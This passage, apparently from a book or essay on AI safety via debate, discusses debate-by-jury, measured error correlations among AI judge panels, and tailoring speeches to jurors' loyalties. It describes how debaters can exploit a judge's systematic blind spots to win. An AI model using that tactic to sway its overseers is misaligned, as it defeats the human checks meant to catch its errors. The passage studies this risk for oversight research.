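In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Konstantinos Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that debaters can exploit a judge's systematic errors by steering the debate towards the judge's blind spots. His partial remedy is debate-by-jury, in which several people judge the same debate. A jury helps when its members' errors are fairly unrelated, because the others can then outvote one juror's mistake. But when jurors share a bias, combining their votes can make the error worse.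 The panels that Carro and colleagues assembled also did badly when most members held the false general belief.

How much a jury helps therefore depends on how often its members go wrong together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine AI models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had given. Kohli calculated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth with a standard formula:

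effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If the errors are unrelated, φ is zero and nine judges give nine effective votes. The measured φ was 0.391, so nine judges give 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

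The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. If the judges had kept the same individual error rates but made unrelated errors, the majority would have been right on about 94%. Methods that give some judges' votes more weight closed at most 11% of the gap. On two similar tasks, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine models agreed on the main task, they were still wrong about 9% of the time, so unanimity was much weaker evidence than it looks. Human annotators' errors were less closely related, giving 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across the three tasks.

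*SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar result for small models deciding whether answers are correct. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. When the judges debated each other before deciding, no group beat its strongest member.

No debaters tried to exploit the judges in these experiments, and sentence comparisons seldom involve anyone's identity, so the correlations could be higher or lower in a debate about exhaust rules. The experiments do show that choosing models from different developers is not enough to make their mistakes independent.

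For human judges, a mixed jury has a further advantage if all its members hear the same speeches. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's broker could sell to both investors with private messages but not with a shared one. Similarly, a speech about hard-working hauliers and a meddling council may win over the haulier but lose a clean-air campaigner. The table extends the earlier example to juries deciding whether the rule worked. It assumes that jurors vote independently and that speeches tailored to hauliers do not affect the campaigner.

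| Jury | Chance of the true verdict without tailoring | Chance when both sides tailor to hauliers |
|---|---|---|
| One haulier | 55% | 48% |
| Three hauliers | 57% | 46% |
| Two hauliers and one campaigner | 73% | 65% |

Adding two more hauliers helps slightly without tailoring but hurts slightly with it, because tailoring pushes each juror's chance of being right below 50%. Replacing one haulier with a campaigner helps much more. She does better here only because she likes the correct answer. On a question whose answer campaigners dislike, the hauliers would correct her.

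Carro and colleagues open their paper with a trial lawyers' maxim, "The case is won or lost in jury selection." A developer selecting jurors would need to find people whose loyalties favor different answers to the question, which is impossible if nearly everyone able to judge it belongs to the same profession or political camp. The developer would also have to collect information about the jurors' loyalties and keep it from the debaters.
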